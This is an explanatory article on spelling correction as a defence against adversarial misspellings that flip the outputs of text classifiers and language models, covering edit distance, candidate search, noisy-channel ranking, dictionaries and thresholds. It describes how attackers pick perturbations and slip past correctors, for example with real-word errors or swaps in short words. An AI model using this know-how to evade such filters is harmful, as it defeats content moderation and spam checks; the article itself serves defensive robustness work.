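# Spelling correction by edit distance and dictionary lookup as a defence against text perturbations

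## What the defence does and which edits it is meant to undo

As a defence, spelling correction rewrites the words of a text before a machine-learning model receives it. It is meant to undo perturbations, which are small changes that leave the meaning clear to a human reader but can alter the model's answer. The component that corrects the spelling is called the corrector, and the classifier or language model that receives the corrected text is the downstream model. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example from film reviews. A sentiment classifier, which labels a review as positive or negative, correctly marked "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. The label turned negative when "beautiful" became "beuatiful", and also when "downbeat" lost its "o" instead. In both cases, a corrector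 fixed the spelling and the label became positive again.

The defence comes from spam filtering. Early filters estimated the chance that an email was spam from the words in it, so spammers misspelled the words that raised the estimate. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, list disguises from real emails, such as "v1@gra" and "r-efin-ance", and argue that no filter could learn them all from examples because there are practically unlimited ways to disguise a word. They built a statistical model that turns the disguised text back into dictionary words. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, placed a corrector directly in front of the spam filter SpamAssassin. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe the same problem in content moderation, where people deliberately misspell words to get hate speech past automatic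 checks.

### Four edits and their effect on a model

Pruthi and colleagues allow an attacker four kinds of single-character edit. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters ("beuatiful"), a drop removes a letter ("beatiful"), an add inserts one ("beauxtiful"), and a keyboard edit replaces a letter with one beside it on a QWERTY keyboard ("beaytiful"). The attacker may not change the first or last letter of a word, and may not edit words shorter than four characters or stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". These limits are based on psycholinguistic studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stayed in place. A small test supports the choice. Human readers could still identify the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews that an attack had caused to be misclassified, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Spammers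 don't keep to these limits and may edit one word several times, as in "V-i-a-g-r-a", which has five extra characters.

How much a misplaced letter matters depends on how the model takes in text. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and maps every string outside it to a single placeholder for unknown words. It therefore replaces "beuatiful" with the placeholder and loses the word that expressed the praise.

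Subword models, which include BERT and today's large language models, have no such gap. They split text into tokens from a fixed inventory. A common word is often one token and a rare string is several, so a typo breaks a familiar word apart. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the harm comes from this fragmentation or only from the longer prompt it produces. On 500 mathematics problems, filler words such as "um" lengthened the prompts from 59 to 63 tokens, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 69.4 to 68.6 percent. Keyboard edits in a tenth of the words lengthened the prompts only to 62 tokens, but accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. However, swaps fragmented the text just as much and left accuracy at 68.2 percent, which weakens the comparison. Stronger evidence that fragmentation does the harm comes from a regression over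 4,160 examples, in which it was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

Subword models also give an attacker more options. Under the rules above, "beautiful" allows 6 swaps, 7 drops and about 200 different insertions. A word-level model replaces nearly all of these variants with the same placeholder, so the attacker effectively has one move, but to a subword model each variant is a different input that might flip the label. Pruthi and colleagues found subword and character-level models more vulnerable for this reason.

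### Edit distance

To undo an edit, a corrector needs a measure of how close two strings are. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, and counts each as 1.

The space of possible edit sequences is far too large for a naive search. The textbook chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* explains the usual method, dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short beginnings of the two words and builds up from there. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of the observed word and the first j letters of the dictionary word. Against an empty string the distance is simply the number of letters, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other cell follows from three neighbours:

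D(i, j) = the smallest of: above + 1, left + 1, diagonal + c

Here "above" is the value one row up, "left" is the value one column back, and "diagonal" is the value one row up and one column back. The three sums stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The term c is 0 if the two current letters are equal and 1 if they differ.

"Beuatiful" and "beautiful" both end in "tiful", and a shared ending adds nothing to the distance, so it is enough to fill in the table for "beua" (down the side) and "beau" (along the top):

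| | – | b | e | a | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **e** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **u** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **a** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The zeros on the diagonal come from the matching "b" and "e". In the cell for "u" against "a", the letters differ, and the smallest value comes from adding one substitution to the 0 above and to the left, which gives 1. The bottom right cell compares "a" with "u". Its three neighbours all hold 1, and moving from any of them adds 1, so the Levenshtein distance is 2. One can substitute both letters, or delete one and reinsert it on the other side of its neighbour.

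That overstates the error, since the writer made only one slip. The Damerau form counts a swap of adjacent letters as a single change by adding a fourth option to the rule. If the last two letters of one string are the last two of the other in reverse order, D(i, j) may also be D(i−2, j−2) + 1. Here "ua" is the reverse of "au" and the cell two steps up the diagonal holds 0, so the distance drops to 1.

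The form is named after Frederick Damerau, whose 1964 paper *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* contains the core of a dictionary corrector. His method assumed that a word not in the dictionary had at most one error, either a wrong, missing or extra letter or a transposition, and searched the dictionary for a word that differed by one such error. In a test on garbled text, it identified the right word for over 95 percent of these errors.

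A corrector that looks only one Levenshtein edit away will never consider "beautiful" as a repair for "beuatiful", because Levenshtein distance counts a swap of adjacent letters as two edits. Raising the limit to two brings in "beautiful", but also many more unrelated words. Code may also give a different distance from a published example if the two use different edit costs. The textbook chapter's worked table assigns a cost of 2 to a substitution, which puts "intention" at distance 8 from "execution", while the unit-cost form gives 5.

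### From the observed word to the corrected text

A dictionary corrector runs through the following steps.

1. It splits the text into words and keeps the spaces and punctuation, so that it can put the text back together.
2. It flags suspects. In the simplest design these are the out-of-vocabulary words, meaning those absent from the corrector's dictionary. "Beuatiful" is one. So is an unusual surname. A real-word error, such as "form" for "from", escapes at this step.
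3. For each suspect it generates candidates, the dictionary words within a set edit distance, usually one or two.
4. It ranks the candidates, for instance by distance, by how common each word is, or by how well each fits the sentence.
5. It replaces the suspect if the best candidate's score reaches the confidence threshold, and otherwise leaves the word as it stands.
6. It passes the reassembled text to the downstream model.

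The fifth step can produce two kinds of mistake. If the corrector changes the surname into a dictionary word, it has made a false correction, because the name was already right. If it replaces a perturbed word with something other than the original word, it has made a wrong repair, and the text looks clean but may have a different meaning.

The corrector that Pruthi and colleagues built is a neural network rather than a dictionary lookup. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, then predicts the intended word from the whole sentence. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. A lookup by edit distance treats the two as different strings and must recover the right word each time. Results for one kind of corrector therefore do not automatically carry over to the other,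 even though both process the text before it reaches the model.

The defence is attractive mainly because it corrects text before the downstream model reads it, so the model needs no retraining. This matters to anyone who rents a model and cannot change its weights. One corrector can serve many models and tasks, and its builder can train or tune it on ordinary text without labels. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, count the typo-corrector as a reusable defence, unlike methods that need separate and expensive training for each task, although they doubt the strength of the correctors then available. According to Sperduti and Moreo, many industrial systems already run a spelling corrector as a pre-processing step, so the defence may take little work to add.

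### Three measures of accuracy

Whether it works is a question with more than one answer, because "accuracy" can refer to different things. Write f for the whole system, corrector and downstream model together, x for a text and y for its right label. The threat model, meaning the list of edits an attacker may make, fixes a set B(x) of permitted versions of x. An attack is a procedure a that picks one version, a(x), out of that set. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In the definitions of Jones and colleagues, each measure is an average over texts:

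- Clean accuracy is the average of 1[f(x) = y]. The texts are unperturbed, but the corrector is switched on, so any harm from false corrections shows up here.
- Accuracy under attack is the average of 1[f(a(x)) = y], for one particular attack a.
- Robust accuracy is the average of the minimum of 1[f(x′) = y] over all x′ in B(x). A text counts only if the system answers correctly on every permitted version.

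Accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it, because a(x) is one member of B(x), and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 clean reviews correctly and an attack finds a harmful edit for 20 of those, so accuracy under attack is 70 percent. If a more thorough search finds harmful edits for another 30, robust accuracy is at most 40 percent, which the first attack was too weak to reveal. The two figures agree only when the attack finds a harmful edit wherever one exists.

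Testing every permitted edit is feasible when the attacker can make only one edit per text. Pruthi and colleagues do this, stopping when an edit flips the label, so their result is exact within that narrow threat model. For two edits, they keep the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence and search for a second one on the remaining words. They acknowledge that the resulting score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues let the attacker alter every word independently, so the number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. The film review has five words long enough to attack, and with only 100 variants of each there would be ten billion combinations. Some researchers therefore compute a certified accuracy, a lower bound that the true robust accuracy may well exceed.

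### Ordinary typos and chosen edits

For the purposes of a defence, a typo differs from an adversarial edit in how it was selected. The two can look identical, since "beuatiful" may be a typing slip or the result of an attacker's search. Deliberate misspellings are not always attacks. Sperduti and Moreo mention writers who stretch "wow" to a dozen letters for emphasis.

Zhu and colleagues randomly picked between 5 and 30 percent of the words in a prompt and changed one randomly chosen character in each, which measures the average harm from careless typing. An adversary who can query the model instead submits one variant after another and keeps the one that produces a wrong answer. The adversary doesn't need to know the model's weights or how the corrector works, because every query passes through both and theiilnal answer reveals whether the variant worked. Real attackers may get only a few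 queries before someone notices, so a worst-case figure can overstate the harm to a deployed system.

A corrector's accuracy on random typos is weak evidence of how well it will stop an attacker who chooses typos deliberately. Suppose it repairs 95 percent of the 200 or so variants of "beautiful". A careless writer will rarely produce one of the ten or so it misses, but an attacker can try all 200 and needs only one that gets through and changes the label.

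## Generating and ranking corrections

Once a corrector has flagged a suspect word, it must find similar words in the dictionary and choose one. The obvious method is to compute the edit distance between the suspect and every word in the dictionary. Comparing two nine-letter words requires a table of 81 cells, so comparing one suspect with 80,000 such words takes about 6.5 million cell calculations. CSpell, a corrector for medical text, has a dictionary of about 600,000 words. The National Library of Medicine's *Candidate Generators* explains that CSpell builds its candidates from the misspelled word to avoid comparing it with all of them.

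### Listing every string one or two edits away

Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, does this in about half a page of Python. His program first ignores the dictionary and lists every string that a single edit can make from the suspect. With 26 letters and a suspect of length n, there are n deletions, n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions:

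n + (n − 1) + 26n + 26(n + 1) = 54n + 25

"Beuatiful" has nine letters, so one edit gives 9 deletions, 8 swaps, 234 replacements and 260 insertions, a total of 511 strings. Some are duplicates. Replacing any letter with itself gives back "beuatiful", and inserting a second "e" before or after the first gives the same string. Removing the duplicates leaves 494. The program looks up each string in the dictionary and keeps the ones it finds. These include "beautiful", because the program counts a swap as one edit. Few strings pass this check. Of the 442 distinct strings that one edit produces from "somthing", only "something" and "soothing" are in Norvig's dictionary.

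To find strings two edits away, the program edits every string from the first round again. A nine-letter word yields about 265,000 strings, many of them repeats. Norvig counts 90,902 distinct ones for "something". Almost all of this work is wasted, since only eight dictionary words lie within two edits of "somthing". The program corrected 35 to 41 words a second in his tests.

Most ordinary misspellings need no more than two edits. The developer of the proofreading service After the Deadline found the right word within two edits 96 percent of the time in his own tests, and a third edit added only 1.5 percentage points. The two-edit figure for CSpell's training set is over 91 percent. In Norvig's two test sets, the right word was more than two edits away for 3 of 270 misspellings and 23 of 400. An attacker can deliberately use more than two edits. "V-i-a-g-r-a" is five edits from "Viagra",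 so a two-edit search misses it unless the corrector strips the hyphens first.

After the Deadline sped up the slow search with a trie, a tree that stores words letter by letter, so words with the same beginning share a branch. The program can abandon a string as soon as no dictionary word begins with the letters checked so far. If it inserts "x" before "beuatiful", for example, it can stop at "xb" and skip the hundreds of second edits that would keep that beginning.

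### Deletion indexes and BK-trees

A deletion index does most of the computation before any word is corrected. Bocek, Hunt and Stiller (2007), in *Fast Similarity Search in Large Dictionaries*, store every string that remains after deleting up to k letters from each dictionary word, with a pointer to the word. With k = 2, "fest" produces eleven entries, including "fest" itself, "est" and "st". To correct a suspect word, the program deletes up to k letters from it in the same way and looks up the results.

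Deletions are enough because two words that differ by any other single edit become identical when a letter is deleted from one or both. "Test" and "fest" differ by a replacement, and both become "est" without their first letter. Similarly, "beuatiful" swaps two letters of "beautiful", and deleting the first "u" from either gives "beatiful".

Two words can share a remainder without being close. "East" and "test" both become "est" after one deletion, although they are two edits apart. The program therefore has to check each candidate. One version by Bocek and colleagues compares the positions of the deleted letters. Another leaves those positions out to save storage and computes each candidate's edit distance instead.

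For "beuatiful" at distance 2, the index needs 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 lookups, compared with about 90,000 for Norvig's method. With a hash table, lookup time does not depend on dictionary size, although a larger dictionary usually returns more candidates to check. The drawback is that the index needs more storage. A seven-letter word produces up to 29 entries, so 80,000 such words can produce about 2.3 million.

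The open-source library SymSpell uses the same idea with Damerau distance. Garbe (2025), who wrote the library, reports in *symspell_rs 6.7.8* that it takes 0.033 milliseconds per word at distance 2 on one core of a 2012 laptop. He also reports that SymSpell is 1,870 times faster than a BK-tree and a million times faster than Norvig's program. He ran both comparisons himself at distance 3, where enumeration takes far more computation, so they give little indication of the gain at distance 2.

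The BK-tree, which Burkhard and Keller described in 1973, organises the dictionary by distance. Each word is a node, and the link from a parent to a child is labelled with the distance between the two words. Suppose the root is "based". "Bared" is one edit away, so it goes on link 1, and "bad" is two edits away, so it goes on link 2. "Bed" is also two edits from "based", but link 2 is taken, so "bed" becomes a child of "bad". "Bead" is three edits away and goes on link 3.

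A search of this tree for words within one edit of "baed" starts at the root, "based", which is one edit away. The triangle inequality is the rule that the distance between two words is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Under this rule, any word within one edit of "baed" should be at most two edits from "based", so the search follows links 1 and 2 and skips link 3. It finds "based", "bared", "bad" and "bed" but misses "bead", which is one swap away from "baed".

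The Damerau rule causes this failure because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It puts "based" one edit from "baed" and "baed" one edit from "bead", but "based" three edits from "bead", because it does not allow deleting the "s" and then swapping the letters on either side of it. A developer can avoid the problem by searching the tree with Levenshtein distance and a limit of 2, then keeping only the results within a Damerau distance of 1.

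At distance 2, a BK-tree search may have to follow five links at every node, those labelled d − 2 to d + 2, where d is the distance between the suspect and the word at that node. Words of up to nine letters are at most nine edits apart, so the search can skip less than half of the possible links at a typical node. According to the documentation of one library on Hackage, a public archive of Haskell code, the BK-tree is slower than a ternary search tree, a compact form of trie, at distances below 3.

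| Method | Work for a nine-letter suspect at distance 2 | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | One distance table per dictionary word | The word list |
| Enumeration | About 90,000 distinct lookups | The word list |
| Deletion index | 46 lookups, plus a check of each word found | Up to 46 entries per nine-letter word |
| BK-tree | One distance table per node visited, with up to five link values to follow from each | One node per word |

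The deletion index is the natural choice for a corrector that stops at distance 2 and has plenty of memory. The BK-tree needs less storage and works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including one that weights some edits more heavily than others.

### Ranking by frequency and by the likely typing error

All five words in the example tree are one Damerau edit from "baed", so edit distance alone cannot rank them. Deleting a letter gives "bad" or "bed", swapping two adjacent letters gives "bead", and inserting a letter gives "based" or "bared".

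Norvig's program picks the most common candidate, using word counts from a text of about 1.1 million words, but it always prefers a candidate one edit away to one two edits away, however rare the closer word is. By default, SymSpell also ranks closer candidates first. The page for *Natural Language Corpus Data* (Norvig, 2009) offers files with larger counts, derived from Google's collection of a trillion words of web text.

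The rule gets some easy cases wrong. It turns "adres" into "acres", which is one edit away, although the writer meant "address", which is two edits away and twice as common in Norvig's text. Writers often leave out one letter of a double but rarely type "d" for "c". On two sets of real misspellings, the program corrected 75 and 68 percent of the words, below Norvig's target of 80 to 90 percent.

The noisy-channel model takes the likely typing error into account. It treats the observed string x as an intended word w that passed through a channel and came out distorted. The best candidate is the w with the highest P(w | x), the probability that the writer meant w after typing x. Bayes' rule gives:

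P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can drop it and choose the word with the largest P(w) × P(x | w). P(w) measures how common the word w is, and P(x | w) measures how often people who mean w type the string x.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, work through the misspelling "acress" with the method of Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), which keeps separate tables of counts for deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. To get from "actress" to "acress", a typist must leave out the "t" after "c". The method estimates the probability of this error by dividing the number of times people typed "c" for "ct" by the number of times "ct" occurs, which gives 0.000117, or about once in 8,500. Kernighan and colleagues filled the tables without hand-corrected examples. They started with equal values,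 ran the corrector on a list of misspellings, counted the errors implied by its answers and repeated the process with the new counts.

The word counts below come from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which had about 404 million words.

| Candidate | Count | P(w) | P("acress" given w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | 120,844 | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | 9,321 | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 |
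| acres | 12,874 | 0.0000318 | 0.0000663 | 2.1 |
| access | 37,038 | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | 686 | 0.0000017 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 220 | 0.00000054 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 |

"Acres" can become "acress" in two ways, because the extra "s" may come before or after the existing one. Jurafsky and Martin list these separately, with a product of 1.0 each, while the table adds them. Ranked by frequency alone, "access" would come second and "actress" fourth. With the error estimates included, "access" falls far down the list and "actress" is almost level with "across".

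The writer meant "actress", so the model ranked the wrong word first by a tiny margin. A builder can adjust the weight of P(w) by raising it to a power λ, tuned on a set of known errors. In this example, any λ below about 0.99 puts "actress" first. A lead this small is a poor reason to rewrite a word, whatever the confidence threshold.

Brill and Moore (2000) extended the error model to groups of letters. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model can explain "fisikle" as a misspelling of "physical" in which "f" replaces "ph", "i" replaces "y", "k" replaces "c" and "le" replaces "al". These replacements match how the word sounds, but single-letter edit distance counts them as several unrelated edits. Brill and Moore's model also accounts for whether a change falls at the beginning, middle or end of a word.

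Error tables of this kind describe accidental typos, and an attacker has no reason to prefer the common ones. Dropping the "t" from "actress" is an effective attack on the corrector in the table, because the corrector then passes "across" to the downstream model. If the builder expects attacks more than ordinary typos, an error model with more even probabilities may be safer, although it loses some accuracy on accidental typos.

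### Ranking by neighbouring words

The typo "acress" came from a description of a woman, in the phrase "versatile acress whose". Jurafsky and Martin replace each candidate's word frequency with the probability that it follows "versatile", multiplied by the probability that "whose" follows it. The first probability is 0.000021 for both "actress" and "across". The second is 0.0010 for "actress" and 0.000006 for "across", which makes "actress" about 170 times more likely in this position. Including the error model raises this ratio to about 2,000.

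The same calculation changes the choice for "baed". Suppose a text collection contains "based" 3,000 times and "bad" 1,000 times, with the other three candidates rarer, and that the corrector treats all five typing errors as equally likely. Frequency alone makes "baed" into "based". Now suppose the word appears in "a baed film", and the collection contains "a bad" 200 times, "bad film" 10 times, and "a based" and "based film" 3 times each. The score for a candidate is proportional to the count of "a" plus the candidate, times the count of the candidate plus "film", divided by the candidate's own count:

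- bad: 200 × 10 / 1,000 = 2
- based: 3 × 3 / 3,000 = 0.003

"Bad" now ranks first by a factor of more than 600. The counts are invented, but the order reverses as long as "bad" is much more common than "based" between "a" and "film". In "a film baed on a novel", the neighbouring words would make "based" the more likely correction again.

The list of candidate corrections also depends on what the builder assumes about the attacker. Pruthi and colleagues' rules don't let the attacker change three-letter words, so "baed" cannot come from "bad" or "bed". A corrector built for that attacker could remove both from the list, but it would then be unable to recover "bad" when an ordinary writer mistyped it as "baed".

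Context can also expose some real-word errors. A large dictionary contains "thew", a rare word for muscular strength, so lookup alone misses the error in "two of thew". But in Jurafsky and Martin's figures from Google's web text, "the" is nearly five million times as likely as "thew" after "two of". To use such evidence, a corrector has to generate candidates for every word, including the correct ones, which creates more chances for false corrections.

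Context ranking works best when the neighbouring words are intact. An early corrector for real-word errors (Mays, Damerau and Mercer, 1991) assumed at most one error per sentence. An attacker can misspell "versatile" and "whose" as well, which leaves little reliable context for correcting any of the three words. Later correctors replaced word-pair counts with neural language models, which use more of the sentence. Alshemali and Kalita used context scores to build a defence for text classifiers.

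### Choosing the dictionary

The dictionary determines which words the corrector flags and which replacements it can offer. If the intended word is missing from the dictionary, no ranking method can recover it. Norvig's program changed "auxillary" to "axillary" (relating to the armpit) because its dictionary did not include "auxiliary". In his larger test set, 11 percent of the intended words were missing from the dictionary.

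Standard word lists leave out many words that people write. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2005 comparison by Ahmad and Kondrak in which a 100,000-word Unix dictionary contained only 73 percent of the distinct words in a set of web searches. The missing words included "multiplayer", "google" and "mallorca". A corrector using that dictionary would flag each of them as a possible typo.

With a larger dictionary, a spellchecker leaves more of these words unchanged but also accepts more typos as valid words. If the dictionary contains "veery", the name of a thrush, the spellchecker will not flag "veery" as a misspelling of "very". Peterson argued for small dictionaries for this reason in 1986. Damerau and Mays found in 1989 that larger ones worked better in practice. The article *Spellcheckers* explains that when people write a rare word, it is more likely to be correct than to be a mistake.

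That finding holds for ordinary writers. An attacker who wants to damage "very" can change it to "veery", which is also in the dictionary. Every rare word spelled almost like a common one gives an attacker another way past the dictionary check, so the best dictionary size for a defence may be smaller than for an ordinary spellchecker. A builder can test this by counting how many dictionary words are one edit away from the words that matter most to the downstream model.

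Adding words to the dictionary also lengthens the list of candidates. A fuller English dictionary adds "band", "bald", "baked", "bred" and "abed" to the five candidates for "baed". Shavrina writes in *5 weird tricks for a good spell-checker* (2018) that a dictionary with millions of words produces too many candidates for frequency ranking to handle well. Norvig's corrector makes this worse because it always ranks an obscure word one edit away above a common word two edits away. Norvig notes that a better error model would let him add obscure words more freely.

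Word lists taken from the web need filtering because they contain misspellings. Google's 2009 corrector took the ten million most frequent strings from a large sample of web pages and used a more elaborate error model to handle the misspellings among them. For SymSpell's English dictionary, Garbe took the simpler approach of keeping only words that appeared in both Google Books, which supplied the frequencies, and SCOWL, a collection of word lists for spellcheckers. After further filtering, about 80,000 words remained.

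Sperduti and Moreo point out that regional variants such as "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form. A dictionary with only the American spelling will flag the British one and probably replace it, since the two are a single edit apart. Including both spellings avoids the replacement and has almost no downside.

For specialised text, the builder can add a domain word list, such as drug names for a medical service or actors and titles for film reviews. SymSpell reads its dictionary from a plain text file with one word and its count per line, so adding terms is easy, but choosing their counts is harder. symspellpy's *Dictionary*, the documentation for a Python version, shows a count of more than 23 billion for "the". A new drug name with a count of 1 will rank below almost any other word at the same edit distance, even when the user misspelled the drug name. A count that is too high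 turns misspelled everyday words into drug names.

A list of protected terms stops the corrector from changing those terms, but does not let it offer them as replacements for other words. This suits usernames and product codes, which the builder wants to preserve but would seldom want to insert. Google's corrector protected numbers, punctuation and single-letter words in this way, and phone keyboards can collect names from the user's contacts and calendar. Capital letters help identify names, but SymSpell expects lower-case input, so the builder has to check for names before converting the text.

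### The unit of edit in other scripts

Counting edits letter by letter suits English because one keystroke usually produces one character. In Korean, several keystrokes combine into one syllable block, and the letters inside it are called jamo. The first block of 감기 (gamgi, "a cold") contains three jamo, and leaving out the last gives 가기 (gagi). The typist missed one key, but software that compares whole blocks counts this as replacing 감 with 가.

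This makes the search much less precise. Unicode has 11,172 precomposed Korean syllable blocks, so replacing one block in every possible way produces 11,171 strings, compared with 25 for an English letter. A deletion index avoids listing them but returns poor candidates. Deleting the first block of 가기 leaves 기, which matches every two-block word that ends in 기. If the corrector first splits the blocks into individual letters (jamo), 감기 becomes five letters, and 가기 differs from it only by the missing ㅁ.

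Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested typos of this kind on 35,030 Korean exam questions. At the highest typo rate, with errors in a quarter of the syllables, one model's accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points. In their sample outputs, KoGEC, an existing Korean grammar corrector, repaired a question with stray jamo outside their blocks but left another unchanged when the typos had produced valid syllables. It also dropped the word for "accounting" from a heavily damaged question about "accounting information". Lee and Lee conclude that correcting the text first is not a stable solution. Their examples support this only for KoGEC, a neural model that rewrites whole sentences, and they did not test a dictionary search over jamo.

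Most people type Japanese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters, which software called an input method converts into Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, show how much a single typing error can change the result. Typing "sanka" gives 参加 ("participation"), but swapping the last two letters gives the meaningless 三亜k.

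| Intended text | Resulting text | Edits at the keyboard | Edits in the visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 参加 ("sanka", participation) | 三亜k ("sanak") | 1 | 3 |
| 乗せる ("noseru", to place on) | の節 ("nosetu") | 1 | 3 |
| 参加 ("sanka", participation) | 酸化 ("sanka", oxidation) | 0 | 2 |

In each row, the intended and resulting text have no characters in common, so comparing visible characters doesn't help find the intended text. For the first two rows, the corrector could convert the text back to Latin letters, find a candidate one edit away and convert that to Japanese. In the third row, the writer typed the right sounds but the input method produced the wrong word, so only the context can reveal the mistake.

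Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven language models on 384 questions. Swapped and replaced keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy, while replacing words with homophones had a limited effect. This is encouraging for keystroke-based correctors, which can at least search for the more harmful errors. However, the test replaced only words from a fixed list of homophones, so it may have missed many of the confusions that occur in real Japanese typing.

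## Setting the threshold for making a correction

A correction helps only if the observed word is corrupted and the candidate is the word the writer intended. Systems often use a single confidence threshold for both conditions, although one can be clear while the other is doubtful.

"Acress" is almost certainly a typo, but the noisy-channel model gives similar scores to "across", "actress" and "acres". Dividing the score for "across" by the total for all six candidates gives it only a 37 percent chance of being the intended word. By contrast, suppose the dictionary lacks "Mallorca" and the only candidate within two edits is "Majorca". "Majorca" would be a good guess if "Mallorca" were a typo, but most people who type "Mallorca" intend that spelling.

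The probability p that a replacement is right is therefore a product:

p = q × r

Here q is the probability that the observed word is corrupted, and r is the probability that the candidate is the intended word if the observed word is corrupted. For "acress", q is close to 1 and r is 0.37, so p = qr is about 0.37. For "Mallorca", made-up values of q = 0.05 and r = 0.9 give p = 0.045. Both replacements would probably be wrong. Using the neighbouring words would help the corrector choose "actress", and adding "Mallorca" to the dictionary would prevent the other error.

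### Deciding whether a word is corrupted

The simplest test for corruption is whether a word is missing from the dictionary. The Python library pyspellchecker, based on Norvig's program, returns any word in its dictionary unchanged. The test misses errors that produce valid English words, which make up 25 to 40 percent of ordinary spelling errors according to estimates cited by Jurafsky and Martin.

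To correct valid words as well, a corrector must compare each candidate with the possibility that the writer typed the right word. Jurafsky and Martin describe a rule that replaces the observed word x with the candidate w only if

log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ

P(x | x) is the probability that the writer meant x, and θ is the threshold. In the example "two of thew", the model assumes that people type a word correctly 95 percent of the time, which makes "the" 35 times as probable as "thew". The natural logarithm of 35 is about 3.6, so the corrector would replace "thew" with θ set to 3 and keep it with θ set to 4. If every typing error became rarer in the same proportion, "thew" would become more probable than "the" once fewer than about one word in 670 was a typo.

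A word's probability under a language model is another clue to whether it needs correcting, because a typo is usually improbable in its sentence. *Towards Trustworthy NLP* (Ge, Hu and Zhao, 2023) measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. When TextBugger, an attack that misspells some words and substitutes others, was used against a small neural classifier, average perplexity rose from 312 to 1,148 on single sentences from film reviews and from 86 to 149 on full-length reviews.

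The altered reviews still had a lower average than the unaltered sentences. A cut-off of 200 would flag the average unaltered sentence and pass the average altered review, so a builder has to set the cut-off using the kind of text the system will receive. Rare names and technical terms are also improbable. Zhu and colleagues combine improbability with word rarity and token fragmentation to detect typos in prompts.

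### Word length and maximum distance

One edit changes a third of a three-letter word but only a ninth of "beautiful". Short words also tend to have more dictionary neighbours, so matching one of those neighbours is weaker evidence that it was the intended word. Malaya, a library for Malay text, discards candidates below a minimum length. It also has a maximum length, above which it does not search for edits.

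A minimum length for the observed word needs more care. Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow an attacker to drop a letter from a four-letter word, so "film" can become "flm", and a corrector that skips three-letter strings will miss it.

Most correctors also limit the number of edits to one or two. The documentation of *Spellcheck*, in the JavaScript library natural, repeats Norvig's estimate that 80 to 95 percent of spelling mistakes are one edit from the intended word. The *spelling module* of Whoosh Reloaded, a Python search library, has a default limit of 2 and describes higher values as "not very effective or efficient". It can also require candidates to start with the same letters as the observed word, since most misspellings leave the first letter unchanged. Requiring the first letter to match would remove "caress" and "cress" from the candidates for "acress".

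pyspellchecker recommends a limit of 1 for longer words, because searching two edits away from a long word takes a long time. A builder worried about wrong replacements would do the reverse. Two edits can turn "cat" into "cow", while a long word usually remains recognisable. The tests in *Spelling Corrector in Python 3*, the code of Norvig's program, include "korrectud" for "corrected" and "inconvient" for "inconvenient", both of which need two edits.

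One way to combine the two limits is to cap the edit distance divided by the candidate's length. With a cap of 0.2, the corrector can make one edit in a five-letter word and up to two in a ten-letter word.

### Similarity ratios

Python's standard library includes a similarity score, which Peters explains in *difflib*. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. To find M, the program takes the longest run of characters that the strings share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. The strings "beuatiful" and "beautiful" share "tiful", then "be", then one letter of the swapped pair. With eight matching characters and 18 characters in total, their score is 16/18, or 0.89.

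One substitution in an n-letter word leaves n − 1 matches, so the score is 2(n − 1)/2n = (n − 1)/n. Swapping two different neighbouring letters usually gives the same score. Dropping a letter lowers the score less, because it also shortens the observed word and so reduces T.

| Letters in the intended word | One substitution | One dropped letter | One added letter | Two substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
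| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A cut-off of 0.8 accepts one substitution only in words of five or more letters, and two only in words of ten or more. It rejects "film" as a correction for "flim", which scores 0.75, and "corrected" as a correction for "korrectud", which scores 0.78. An attacker who knows the cut-off can focus on swaps in four-letter words.

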